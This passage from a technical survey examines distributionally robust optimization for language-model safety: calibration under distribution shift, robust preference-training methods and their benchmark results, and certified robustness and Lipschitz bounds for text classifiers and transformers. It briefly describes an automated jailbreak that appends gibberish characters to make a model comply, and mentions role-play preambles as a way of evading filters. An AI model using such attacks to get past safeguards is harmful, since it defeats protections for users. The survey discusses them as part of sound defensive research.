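Calibrating on a finite sample adds little error. With 1,000 calibration scores, a target of 90% and $\rho=2\%$, the formula of Aolaritei and colleagues guarantees 89.9% coverage under every distribution in the set. The formula doesn't depend on the dimension of a prompt embedding, so it avoids the curse of dimensionality.

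Because the bound uses scores, it also applies to new prompts whose answers have scores that already occur in the log. It covers conditional shift too. If an outbreak of food poisoning makes 1% of the answers dangerous, $\rho=1\%$ allows for the change in their true harm scores.

However, the developer must now predict how the scores will change, which is close to assuming the answer, as with the Wasserstein ball on scores. The developer could instead bound the shift in the prompts and use a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the score. A shift of size $(r,\rho)$ in the prompts then produces a shift of at most $(Lr,\rho)$ in the scores. But this again requires a distance between prompts and a smoothness bound on the whole model.

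Scores also don't show which prompts have changed. Suppose 3% of the traffic will switch to Swahili, and the developer has already found the assistant to be safe in Swahili. A group bound could use that finding, but a bound based only on scores, with $\rho=3\%$, must allow for all of those answers being harmful, so it adds 3 percentage points to the failure rate. Because this bound always adds $\rho$ in full, certifying a failure rate of one in 10,000 requires confidence that less than 0.01% of the scores will change by more than $r$.

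Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method only on image classifiers. For MNIST and ImageNet, they added noise to the pixels and gave a known share of the images wrong labels, so they could set $\rho$ to that share. An estimated Lipschitz constant made $r$ too large to be useful, so they replaced it with 2. The theorem does not apply to that choice, which happened to give the required coverage in all their tests.

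Aolaritei and colleagues also used iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs in which the test images come from cameras in new places. Nobody knew $r$ or $\rho$ in advance, so they tried a grid of values and used the test labels to see which reached 90% coverage. The best of these gave prediction sets of about 7 labels out of 182. An ambiguity set of this form can therefore describe a real shift without being uselessly large, but they needed the test labels to find it. Anyone who has labelled photographs from the new cameras could calibrate on those directly instead.

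## Robust preference training for language models

The bounds discussed so far are for evaluating an assistant after training. Several research groups have instead used DRO during training, at the stage where a model learns which answers people prefer. Preference data come from particular annotators judging answers to particular prompts, and the people who later use the model may prefer different answers.

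### The loss that the adversary raises

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt $x$, a response $y^+$ that an annotator preferred and a response $y^-$ that the annotator rejected. The method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a hidden reward $r$ and the annotator picks a response with reward $r_1$ over one with reward $r_2$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$.

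Suppose a model $\pi$ maximises its expected reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reward of a response then equals $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we subtract one reward from another, so the model's own probabilities can take the place of a separate reward model. The loss on one comparison is

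$$\ell=\ln(1+e^{-m}),\qquad m=\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right].$$

The number $m$ is the margin. Training starts from the reference model, so every margin is initially 0 and every loss is about 0.69. A margin of 2 lowers the loss to 0.13, and a margin of −2 raises it to 2.13. Reversing the label on a comparison adds $m$ to its loss.

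Even a perfect worst-case bound on this loss would limit only how much the model disagrees with annotators, not how much harm it does. If the annotators preferred a harmful answer, a model that also prefers it has a low loss.

### Shifting whole comparisons

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, define an ambiguity set around the joint distribution of prompts, response pairs and labels, so all of them can shift at once. The set is a Wasserstein ball in Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) and a KL ball in KLDPO.

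Their main theorem compares two sets of parameters. The first, $\hat\theta$, minimises the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball around $n$ comparisons. The second, $\theta^W$, does the same for a ball of equal radius around the distribution that produced them. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^W\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{K}{\gamma\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

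$K$ is an upper limit on the loss and $\gamma$ a lower limit on how sharply it curves. The theorem assumes a log-linear model, which scores each response by a weighted sum of fixed features and learns only the weights. It also assumes data coverage, meaning that under every distribution in the ball, the feature differences between the two responses vary by at least $\lambda$ in every direction.

The error shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of 4. KLDPO has the same rate, with a constant that grows exponentially with the largest possible loss. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis would improve the rate.

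The constants are also large. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and there are 100 features, with parameter vectors of length at most 1. Feature vectors also have length at most 1, which keeps $\lambda$ below 0.04. Any two such parameter vectors are at most 2 apart, and the theorem guarantees a smaller distance at 95% confidence only after about 166 million comparisons.

The coverage assumption also limits the radius. A KL ball large enough to include a distribution with all its probability on one comparison violates the assumption, because a single comparison covers only one direction.

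### From the theorem to the code

Nobody can solve the exact problem for a large network, so Xu and colleagues approximate it. WDPO repeats four steps:

1. Compute the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of comparisons.
2. Compute the gradient of each comparison's loss with respect to its input, take the root mean square of the gradients' lengths, and multiply by a constant $\rho_0$.
3. Add this penalty to the DPO loss.
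4. Take a gradient step on the model's weights.

KLDPO repeats three:

1. Compute the DPO loss $\ell_i$ of every comparison in the batch.
2. Give each comparison a weight proportional to $\exp((\ell_i-\bar\ell)/\tau)$, where $\bar\ell$ is the batch average and $\tau$ a fixed temperature.
3. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss.

WDPO's penalty approximates a small type-2 Wasserstein ball. The result Xu and colleagues cite for this approximation requires the radius to shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, which suits sampling error better than distribution shift. The loss has no gradient with respect to text or labels. For text, the code instead uses the gradient with respect to the model's internal embeddings of the words. The penalty therefore discourages sensitivity to small changes in wording but ignores the possibility that users prefer the other response.

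The code also drops the square root, because an average over the few comparisons on one processor is noisy. Xu and colleagues justify this by noting that $\sqrt x<x$ when $x>1$. But if the mean squared gradient is below 1, the inequality reverses, and the penalty in the code is smaller than the one it replaces.

KLDPO's weights have the exponential form of the KL worst case, but the code fixes $\tau$ and lets the radius vary. The radius is zero at the first step, when all losses are equal, and can later become very large. Some of the Llama runs used $\beta = 0.01$, $\tau = 0.005$ and batches of 128 comparisons. With these settings, a comparison with a margin of 0 gets about 17,000 times the weight of one with a margin of 0.1. If one comparison takes all the weight, the KL divergence from equal weights is $\ln 128$, or about 4.9.

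Xu and colleagues write down an explicit DRO objective, but their programs minimise a different one. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, classes the work as an explicit DRO formulation, which is true only of the written objective.

### Fear, anger and the leaderboard

Their clearest test of shifting preferences used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and a classifier that scores text for emotions. They labelled pairs of completions using a mixture of the fear and anger scores, with more weight on fear. After training, they scored the models' text with mixtures that gave anger increasing weight. DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse as the mixture changed. Both robust versions stayed stable and beat DPO under the shift.

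A second test trained Llama 3.2 1B on pairs of objectives from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores responses on 19 objectives, and evaluated it on five, three of them absent from training. WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five in each of three set-ups. The five did not include ArmoRM's safety objective.

For the third test, they generated ten answers per prompt, paired the answers that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest, and trained three Llama models on the pairs. They then ran the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six ability tests. These are the three with the largest changes:

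| Model and method | Instruction following | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, DPO | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, WDPO ($\rho_0=0.01$) | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, KLDPO ($\tau=0.05$) | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, WDPO ($\rho_0=0.005$) | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, KLDPO ($\tau=0.005$) | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
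| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, KLDPO ($\tau=0.01$) | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

KLDPO greatly improved instruction following but made the 8B model worse at multistep reasoning. Most of that loss came from two of the three reasoning tasks. On one of those two, which asks where objects are, the score fell from 0.40 to 0.26. WDPO needs two gradient computations per step, and Xu and colleagues did not have the computing power to run it on the 8B model.

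The leaderboard is an odd test of preference shift because its questions mostly have correct answers that do not depend on who is asking. It measures how much ability a model keeps or gains during preference training.

### Reweighting for new prompts

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) addresses shifts in prompts, measured by total variation. It applies DRO to DPO and to the older method of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a reward model on comparisons and then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

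At each step, the algorithm draws a batch and finds the weights that maximize the weighted loss within total variation $\rho$ of equal weights. It takes a share $\rho$ of the weight from the comparisons with the lowest losses and gives all of it to the one with the highest. At $\rho=0.2$, the easiest fifth of the batch gets no weight, and the hardest comparison gets over a fifth. At $\rho=1$, the model learns from only one comparison per batch.

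For linear reward models, Mandal and colleagues prove that the robust loss comes within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, each with a batch of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes roughly 10,000 times as many draws from the data. Their theorem for the second stage of RLHF covers natural policy gradient, but their experiments use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is more common for language models.

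They trained reward models based on Gemma 2B with 400,000 comparisons from a dataset called Unified-Feedback. RewardBench, the test below, measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers first:

| Radius $\rho$ | Average | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3% | 66.8% | 81.0% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 68.9% | 80.8% |
| 0.2 | 72.9% | 71.4% | 80.9% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 52.1% | 71.2% |
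| 1.0 | 46.4% | 44.7% | 48.2% |

Small radii improved reasoning and left safety unchanged. Large radii made both much worse, as expected when a few hard or mislabelled comparisons dominate every batch. Mandal and colleagues say they do not know why DRO should help with reasoning in particular.

In these papers' main experiments, the safety column comes closest to measuring harmful behaviour. After robust PPO, the language model gave the safer answer the higher probability in 38.5% to 41.2% of cases, compared with 40.0% after ordinary PPO. On HHH Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, robust DPO scored 70.6% at its best radius and 64.5% at its worst, compared with 69.2% for ordinary DPO. Such scores measure which of two ready-made answers a model favours, not how often it writes a harmful one.

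### Shifting only the labels

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object that an adversary who controls whole comparisons can concentrate on prompts and responses that rarely occur. They argue that the remaining uncertainty is about what people prefer, since developers choose the prompts and generate the responses. Their method, DPO-PRO, therefore lets the adversary change only the preference labels.

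It needs a probability $q$ that people prefer the first of two responses, perhaps from several annotators' votes or from a reward model. The adversary may replace $q$ with any $p$ in a chi-squared ball:

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho .$$

It moves $p$ as far as possible against the model's current preference, to $q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ if the model favours the first response. There is nothing to search for, so the method costs almost nothing extra and solves its robust problem without approximation. With $\rho=0.1$, the best margin for a single comparison changes as follows:

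| Share who prefer the first response | Worst-case share | Best margin, ordinary DPO | Best margin, DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44.5% | 0.41 | 0 |
| 80% | 67.4% | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| 99% | 95.9% | 4.60 | 3.14 |

When annotators are nearly split, the model learns to favor neither response. If each comparison has only a yes-or-no label, then $q$ is 0 or 1, the ball has no width, and DPO-PRO reduces to ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing such labels with probabilities slightly above 0 or slightly below 1.

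The experiments tested the method on Phi-3-mini with UltraFeedback, a dataset of 60,000 comparisons, and added noise by mixing each preference probability with its reverse. The results are the shares of generated answers that a reward model scored above the preferred answer in the data. Dr. DPO is an earlier robust method for noisy comparisons.

| Method | No noise | 30% reversed | 60% reversed |
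|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO scores best on the reward model's measures at every noise level, but both competing methods did better at 30% noise. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the competing methods' answers were preferred at every noise level except the highest.

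A second experiment used data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that phones new and expectant mothers with health advice. Llama 3 8B had to turn instructions such as "prioritise young mothers" into formulas for choosing whom to call. With 30% label noise, DPO-PRO's formulas beat those in the training data in 63.9% of comparisons, and DPO's did in 45.0%. Without noise, DPO-PRO did worse than DPO, winning only 35.3% of comparisons while DPO won 55.0%.

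### Groups, prompts and labels together

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-Free RLHF* (Ramesh et al., 2024) adapts group DRO to preferences. The method computes a separate DPO loss for each group of annotators, so it suits a developer who knows which group each annotator belongs to, such as their country.

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) combines group weights with two other kinds of shift. Group shares may change within a total variation ball. Within each group, prompt embeddings may move within a Wasserstein ball, and a fraction $\rho^S$ of the labels may reverse. Each kind of shift has its own radius.

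In each round of training, the algorithm perturbs each prompt's embedding to raise the loss, increases the weights of the groups with high losses, and then updates the model. Like Sinha and colleagues, Jian and Yang penalize moving an embedding at a fixed rate, but they also cap how far any one prompt can move. The method therefore does not cover the case where a few users ask about something entirely new. Their theorem makes assumptions like those of Xu and colleagues and gives the same $n^{-1/4}$ rate up to a logarithmic factor, where $n$ is now the size of the smallest group.

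They tested the method on the same emotion data. Their groups were six clusters that an algorithm found in the text. They changed the clusters' shares, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms and altered the mixture of rewards behind the labels. These are the percentages of comparisons that Qwen 2.5 0.5B ranked correctly:

| Method | No shift, average | No shift, worst group | All three shifts, average | All three shifts, worst group |
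|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 | 77.8 | 82.6 | 76.4 |
| WDPO | 84.9 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 78.8 |
| TPO, groups only | 84.9 | 77.3 | 82.1 | 76.1 |
| TPO, labels only | 85.6 | 78.3 | 83.2 | 76.1 |
| TPO, prompts only | 85.9 | 83.8 | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| TPO, all three | 87.0 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 79.9 |

Most of the gain comes from perturbing the prompts. Using group weights alone, which amounts to Ramesh and colleagues' method, did slightly worse than DPO under the combined shift. On the worst group, the shift lowered the full method's score by 5.2 points and DPO's by only 1.4, but the full method still finished ahead because it had started 7 points higher.

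WDPO's advantage did not carry over to Llama 3.2 1B. Its average accuracy there under the combined shift was 86.7%, below DPO's 87.4%.

### Shifting spans of a response

Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, apply DRO within responses. They start from a variant of RLHF that rewards individual tokens, and divide each response into at most eight spans of at least 16 tokens. They cut where the model gave its chosen token a probability below 5%, which often happens between steps of an argument. The adversary gives more weight to the spans with the highest losses.

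One version uses a KL ball of radius 0.01, which would let the weight on a tenth of the spans rise from 10% to 14.5%. Unlike KLDPO, it recalculates the temperature for each batch, so the radius stays at 0.01. The other version uses a chi-squared ball of radius 0.1. Both versions increase training time by about a sixth.

The method was up to 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its non-robust counterpart on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and up to 2.7 points more accurate on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Jin and colleagues say that the method targets natural shifts, such as a change of language or format, and that defending against adversarial prompts is a separate problem.

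Its ambiguity set is hard to interpret as a forecast of deployment, because no change in users' prompts would make the third step of an argument more common without the first two. The worst case here directs training effort towards difficult passages.

### Whether the sets contained the test shifts

KLDPO only reweights its data, so in the emotion test it could not reverse the label on a pair. A population that prefers the other response therefore lay outside its ball at any temperature. The theorem's ball can include such a population because it is centered on the true distribution, where the Bradley–Terry model gives either response some chance of winning. The emotion scores lie between 0 and 1, so a new mixture can move a preference probability at most from 73% to 27%. If the prompts and responses stay the same, a KL radius of 0.46 covers that shift.

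Whether DPO-PRO's ball contains the true preference share depends on how clear the preference is. If 90% of people truly prefer one response, 30% noise lowers the recorded share to 66%, and the ball needs a radius of 0.26 to include the true share. With 60% noise, the recorded share falls to 42% and the ball needs a radius of 0.95. The largest radius tested, 0.1, is too small in both cases. It would cover a true share of 70% with 30% noise, but not with 60%.

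| Method | Settings tried | What changed in the test | Inside the set around the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDPO | $\rho_0$ of 0.005 and 0.01 | Emotion mixture, reward objectives | The penalty ignores label changes |
| KLDPO | $\tau$ from 0.005 to 0.1 | The same | No |
| Mandal and colleagues | $\rho$ from 0.1 to 1 | New datasets | No, for unseen prompts |
| DPO-PRO | $\rho$ from 0.008 to 0.1 | Reversed preferences | Only where people are fairly evenly split |
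| TPO | Separate radii for groups, prompts and labels | Matching changes at all three levels | Possibly, if the radii were large enough |
| Jin and colleagues | 0.01 (KL), 0.1 (chi-squared) | Language, format, difficulty | No |

The experiments give little guidance on choosing a radius. Mandal and colleagues found that the best value was 0.2 on RewardBench, 0.8 on HHH Alignment and 0.4 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. DPO-PRO did better with a small radius when the labels were clean and a large one when they were very noisy, but a developer who knew how noisy the labels were would have less need of the method.

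### Robustness or ordinary regularisation

Most of the test shifts lay outside the sets, so something other than coverage must explain many of the gains. This is most likely regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. For example, a model that has learned less about fear should lose less performance when the scoring changes to anger.

For two of the methods, the mathematics settles part of the question. Kim and colleagues prove that DPO-PRO's loss equals the DPO loss plus a penalty on large margins, which is strongest when annotators disagree. TPO's protection against reversed labels has a similar form:

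$$\ln(1+e^{-m})+\rho^S\max(m,0).$$

For positive margins, this is the same as label smoothing, which trains a model as if a fixed share of the labels were wrong. With $\rho^S=0.05$, the best margin is 2.9 instead of infinity.

Xu and colleagues compared their methods with early stopping. Ordinary DPO on Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.48 on instruction following whether they stopped it after two, four or six passes over the data. KLDPO scored 0.56 after two passes, so shorter training alone does not explain that gain.

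KLDPO's 8B results look less impressive beside Jian and Yang's ordinary DPO baseline. Jian and Yang also trained Llama 3.1 8B on ArmoRM's preferences, but with different data and for a single pass. Their baseline scored 0.75 on instruction following, 0.20 on mathematics and 0.38 on multistep reasoning, almost the same as KLDPO's 0.75, 0.22 and 0.36. Xu and colleagues' DPO run had scored only 0.03 on mathematics. KLDPO may mainly have prevented damage that better data or settings would also have prevented. Jian and Yang's own method gained up to 4 points over their stronger baseline on instruction following and less than 1.5 on each of the other tests.

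The KL version of Jin and colleagues' method scored 40.5% on LiveCodeBench, the same as plain supervised fine-tuning, which uses neither preferences nor DRO.

Mandal and colleagues' robust DPO also improved accuracy on held-out comparisons from Unified-Feedback, its training dataset, where there was no distribution shift. Accuracy rose steadily from 60.9% with ordinary DPO to 64.5% at radius $\rho=1$. A method that trades performance on familiar data for protection elsewhere would normally lose accuracy on this test. To separate protection against shift from a general improvement in training, researchers would have to tune ordinary DPO's $\beta$, learning rate and label smoothing as thoroughly as they tune the radius, then compare the methods on a shift measured in advance.

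## Distance, support and radius when the input is open-ended text

Even a developer who could measure the coming shift would need an ambiguity set that contains the shifted distribution and whose worst-case harm is low enough to be useful. For text, whether a set meets both conditions depends on which strings it allows, how the distance between two strings is defined, how fast harm can rise with that distance, and how large the radius is.

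### A log covers almost no possible prompts

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{1000}=10^{5000}$ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. A log of a billion prompts contains at most one in $10^{4991}$ of them.

The number of possible inputs hardly matters for sampling error, because Hoeffding's inequality and the rule of three don't depend on it, but it matters a great deal under a shift. A ball that only reweights the logged prompts gives no probability to any others. An unrestricted total variation ball of radius $\varepsilon$ lets a share $\varepsilon$ of the traffic become any string, which can raise the bound by as much as $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=1$, the problem is ordinary robust optimization over all strings.

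Nearly all of these strings are gibberish that no ordinary user will send, but the developer can't leave them out, because attackers do send gibberish. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published an automated attack that searches for apparently meaningless characters that make a model comply when added to a request. The developer can enforce some limits, such as a maximum length, but a limit of 100 tokens still leaves about $10^{500}$ strings.

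The chance that the next prompt is not in the log is about equal to the share of logged prompts that occur exactly once, by a standard estimate due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If 950,000 of a million logged prompts occur once, about 95% of tomorrow's prompts will be new even if the distribution hasn't shifted. A useful uncertainty set therefore has to include new prompts that resemble logged ones, without including every possible prompt.

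Even when only small changes are allowed, the number of possible texts grows quickly with the number of changes. A text from AG News can have up to 85,686 variants that differ by a single character, and allowing two changes gives billions (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025, *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*). Many verifiers use interval bound propagation, which encloses the allowed inputs in a box and tracks how far the network's outputs can range. But if any character may change at any position, the box contains the embeddings of every text of the same length. Earlier verifiers avoided this mostly by allowing only substitutions from short lists of synonyms.

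### Close texts with opposite answers

A ground cost should make two prompts close when similar behaviour from the assistant would be equally safe on both. Neither edit distance nor embedding distance guarantees this. Consider three harmless messages:

| | Message | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | My doctor has now approved the new tablets. Should I start them? | Yes |
| B | My doctor has not approved the new tablets. Should I start them? | No |
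| C | The cardiologist wants Friday's blood test first, but the prescription is here on the counter. Tonight? | No |

A and B differ by one letter, while B and C have few words in common. An embedding that mainly reflects topic will also place A and B close together. If someone pastes B at the end of a long email about a holiday, an embedding of the whole text may be close to those of other holiday emails, although the answer is still no. Better embeddings may handle these cases, but the developer would need assurance about all the cases nobody has tried.

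Both kinds of error weaken the Lipschitz bound, which adds $L\,r$ to the trial average. $L$ tends to be large when close prompts need opposite answers. If prompts that need the same answer are far apart, a harmless change in how people write requires a larger $r$.

Suppose A and B are 0.1 apart, and the assistant should say yes to A at least 90% of the time and to B at most 10% of the time. The probability of a yes must then change by at least 0.8 over a distance of 0.1, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 8. A model with a constant of 2 could change that probability by only 0.2, so it would miss at least one of the two targets. Forcing a model to be smooth can therefore make it less safe. A perfect assistant's harm score would be zero on both messages, so the score wouldn't change between them, but a developer can't prove that the harm score is smooth by bounding how fast the model's answers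 change.

### Learned distances and perturbed embeddings

One response is to learn the distance from examples. People judge which pairs of prompts call for the same response, and a network learns to place those pairs close together. If this works, both $L$ and $r$ can shrink. Any certificate still depends on the learned distance, which may be wrong on the new kinds of prompt that a shift brings. Tests on held-out pairs can show that the network rarely misplaces similar pairs, but an attacker needs only one misplaced pair. In the limit, this approach is as circular as measuring distances between harm scores.

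Another approach is to train the model against perturbed embeddings, as Jian and Yang did for preferences. This can improve results on shifted data, but it gives no robustness guarantee unless the search for perturbations provably finds the worst one.

Even a valid certificate in embedding space may guarantee little about text. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that such certificates typically don't cover edits "of any magnitude". This can happen for two reasons. First, if the nearest other token is 0.5 away, a ball that lets each token's vector move by at most 0.4 contains only the original text. Second, inserting one word near the start shifts every later word, so comparing the two texts position by position shows large changes throughout.

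### Certificates for a bounded number of edits

Other certificates apply to the text directly and guarantee that a classifier's label stays the same after any $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions. A developer could use one for a filter that labels prompts as dangerous or harmless.

One way to obtain the guarantee is to delete tokens at random. The method removes each token with probability $p$, classifies what remains, and repeats this thousands of times. The most common label wins. Now suppose someone replaces $r$ tokens. With probability $p^r$, the deletions remove all of the replacements, and the classifier sees exactly what it would have seen in the original. So if a label's expected share of the votes was $v$, its new share $v'$ satisfies

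$$v-(1-p^r)\;\le\;v'\;\le\;v+(1-p^r).$$

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) shows that, with two labels, the winning label keeps its majority after any mixture of $r$ edits whenever $v-1+p^r>1/2$, where $v$ is its share of the vote and $p$ is the probability of deleting each token. If $p=0.9$ and $v=0.95$, the label survives any five edits. A unanimous vote raises the limit only to six. Deleting 99% of the tokens as well would raise it to 68, but the classifier would then receive only about one token in a hundred.

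Longer texts can lose a larger share of their tokens and still be recognisable, so Huang and colleagues raise the deletion rate with length. Once the rate exceeds a set minimum, their basic method keeps about the same expected number of tokens from every text. They tested it on reviews, spam and unreliable news, using 4,000 copies with random deletions to certify each text. The average certified radius was more than 50% larger than with earlier methods, and accuracy fell by at most about 2%.

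The reported median number of texts covered by a certificate also rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that corresponds to only four or five more edits. Such a text has about 20 million neighbours at one edit, so each additional edit adds roughly seven orders of magnitude.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues get certificates without random sampling. They calculate how much each layer of a small convolutional classifier can amplify a change, using a version of edit distance that also applies to sequences of vectors. They then rescale the layers so that one character edit changes the gap between any two labels' scores by at most 1. If the top label leads by 2.3, two edits cannot change the prediction. The check requires one run of the classifier, which usually takes a few milliseconds.

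For each dataset, this table shows the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. "Actually robust" is the share of texts the classifier still labelled correctly when the researchers tried every possible single edit.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Actually robust, one edit | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
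| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| IMDB film reviews | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

The Fake-News results come from only 50 texts. Elsewhere, the certificate misses a large share of the robust texts. The smoothness constraint also lowered accuracy in a separate comparison on SST-2, from 87.2% with ordinary training to 66.6%. A classifier that always gives the same label would score 55.7%.

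The method doesn't cover transformers, partly because they usually take tokens rather than characters as input, and changing one letter can alter how the surrounding characters group into tokens.

The chance-constraint test of Chen and colleagues needs a trustworthy lower bound on the distance from each logged prompt to a failure, and edit certificates can supply one. Suppose a filter labels every logged prompt correctly, and making up to five edits to a prompt never changes its label. A prompt that changes the label is then at least six edits away. A shift that averages 0.06 edits per prompt can therefore change the label on at most $0.06/6=1\%$ of the traffic.

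But real shifts involve far more than 0.06 edits per prompt. Rewording a question can change most of its tokens, and a 200-word role-play preamble takes at least 200 insertions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. A certificate can also hold for the wrong behaviour because, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, it shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. An assistant with a one-edit certificate for message A would have to give the same answer to message B.

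### How fast a transformer's output can change

For each token, a transformer's attention layer computes a weighted average over the tokens, with weights that depend on dot products between their vectors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

The proof is easiest to follow when each of the $N$ tokens is a single number $x_j$. The output for token $i$ is then

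$$f_i=\sum_{j=1}^N P_{ij}x_j,\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{e^{a x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_i x_k}},$$

where $a$ is a fixed non-zero weight. If $x_i=0$, every token gets equal weight, and the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N)+\frac1N .$$

With $a=1$ and the tokens 0, 3 and −3, the variance is 6, so the output for the first token changes about 6.3 times as fast as its input. With the tokens 0, 30 and −30, the output changes about 600 times as fast. The variance has no upper limit, so the derivative has none either.

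Real models receive tokens from a finite vocabulary, so their inputs are bounded. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih agree that attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded set, although the constant depends on the set's size. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), known bounds grow with both the length of the sequence and the size of its vectors. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) explains that, for vectors of limited size, the constant of one attention layer grows with the square root of the length. Making a prompt 100 times as long can therefore make the layer's constant 10 times as large, and a standard bound for the whole network multiplies the constants of its layers.

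A finite Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee a useful bound. Under edit distance, any two different prompts are at least one edit apart, and harm scores differ by at most 1, so every assistant has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The resulting bound is the trial average plus the average number of edits per prompt, so the bound is uninformative once that number reaches 1.

Another option is to change the architecture. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih replace the dot product in attention with a negative squared distance. This makes the Lipschitz constant finite for token vectors of any size, as long as the layer uses the same matrix for queries and keys. Their bound on the constant still grows slightly faster than the square root of the input length. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) gives a design whose output changes no more than the token vector being processed,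 provided the rest of the context stays fixed.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, measured what such constraints cost. They removed layer normalisation, rescaled the attention scores, and limited how much each weight matrix could amplify its input throughout training. With a model of 2 million parameters trained on Shakespeare, they kept the constant below 2 and reached 60% accuracy at predicting the next token. Web text was much harder for their models of 145 million parameters:

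| Model | Limit on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | None | 39.4% |
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Constrained | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% |
| Constrained | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |

The last model matched the ordinarily trained one, but used four times as much data. The bound guarantees that its output scores move by at most 0.01 only if the input changes by no more than $10^{-266}$. The model with a constant of 10 has the same guarantee for input changes of up to 0.001, but it predicts barely half as many tokens correctly as the ordinary model.

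A bound of $10^{264}$ probably vastly overstates the model's real sensitivity. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one, and Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case. Methods that compute tighter bounds might therefore help. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

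Even if the constant is small for one prediction, differences can accumulate over a whole answer, because each token the model generates becomes part of its next input. Suppose rewriting a prompt changes each next-token distribution by at most 0.001 in total variation, whatever the preceding tokens. Over 500 tokens, the two answers are the same with probability at least $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%, so expected harm could rise by as much as 0.39.

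Local certificates bound how much a model's output can change around a particular input, rather than relying on a single constant for all inputs. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) bounds how far the output of one attention head can move in a chosen direction when its input tokens vary within stated sets. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard in general, even for two tokens, but the method can find it efficiently if the developer lists the allowed substitutions for each token. For continuous changes, the method gives an upper bound whose guaranteed error shrinks roughly with the square of the perturbation radius.

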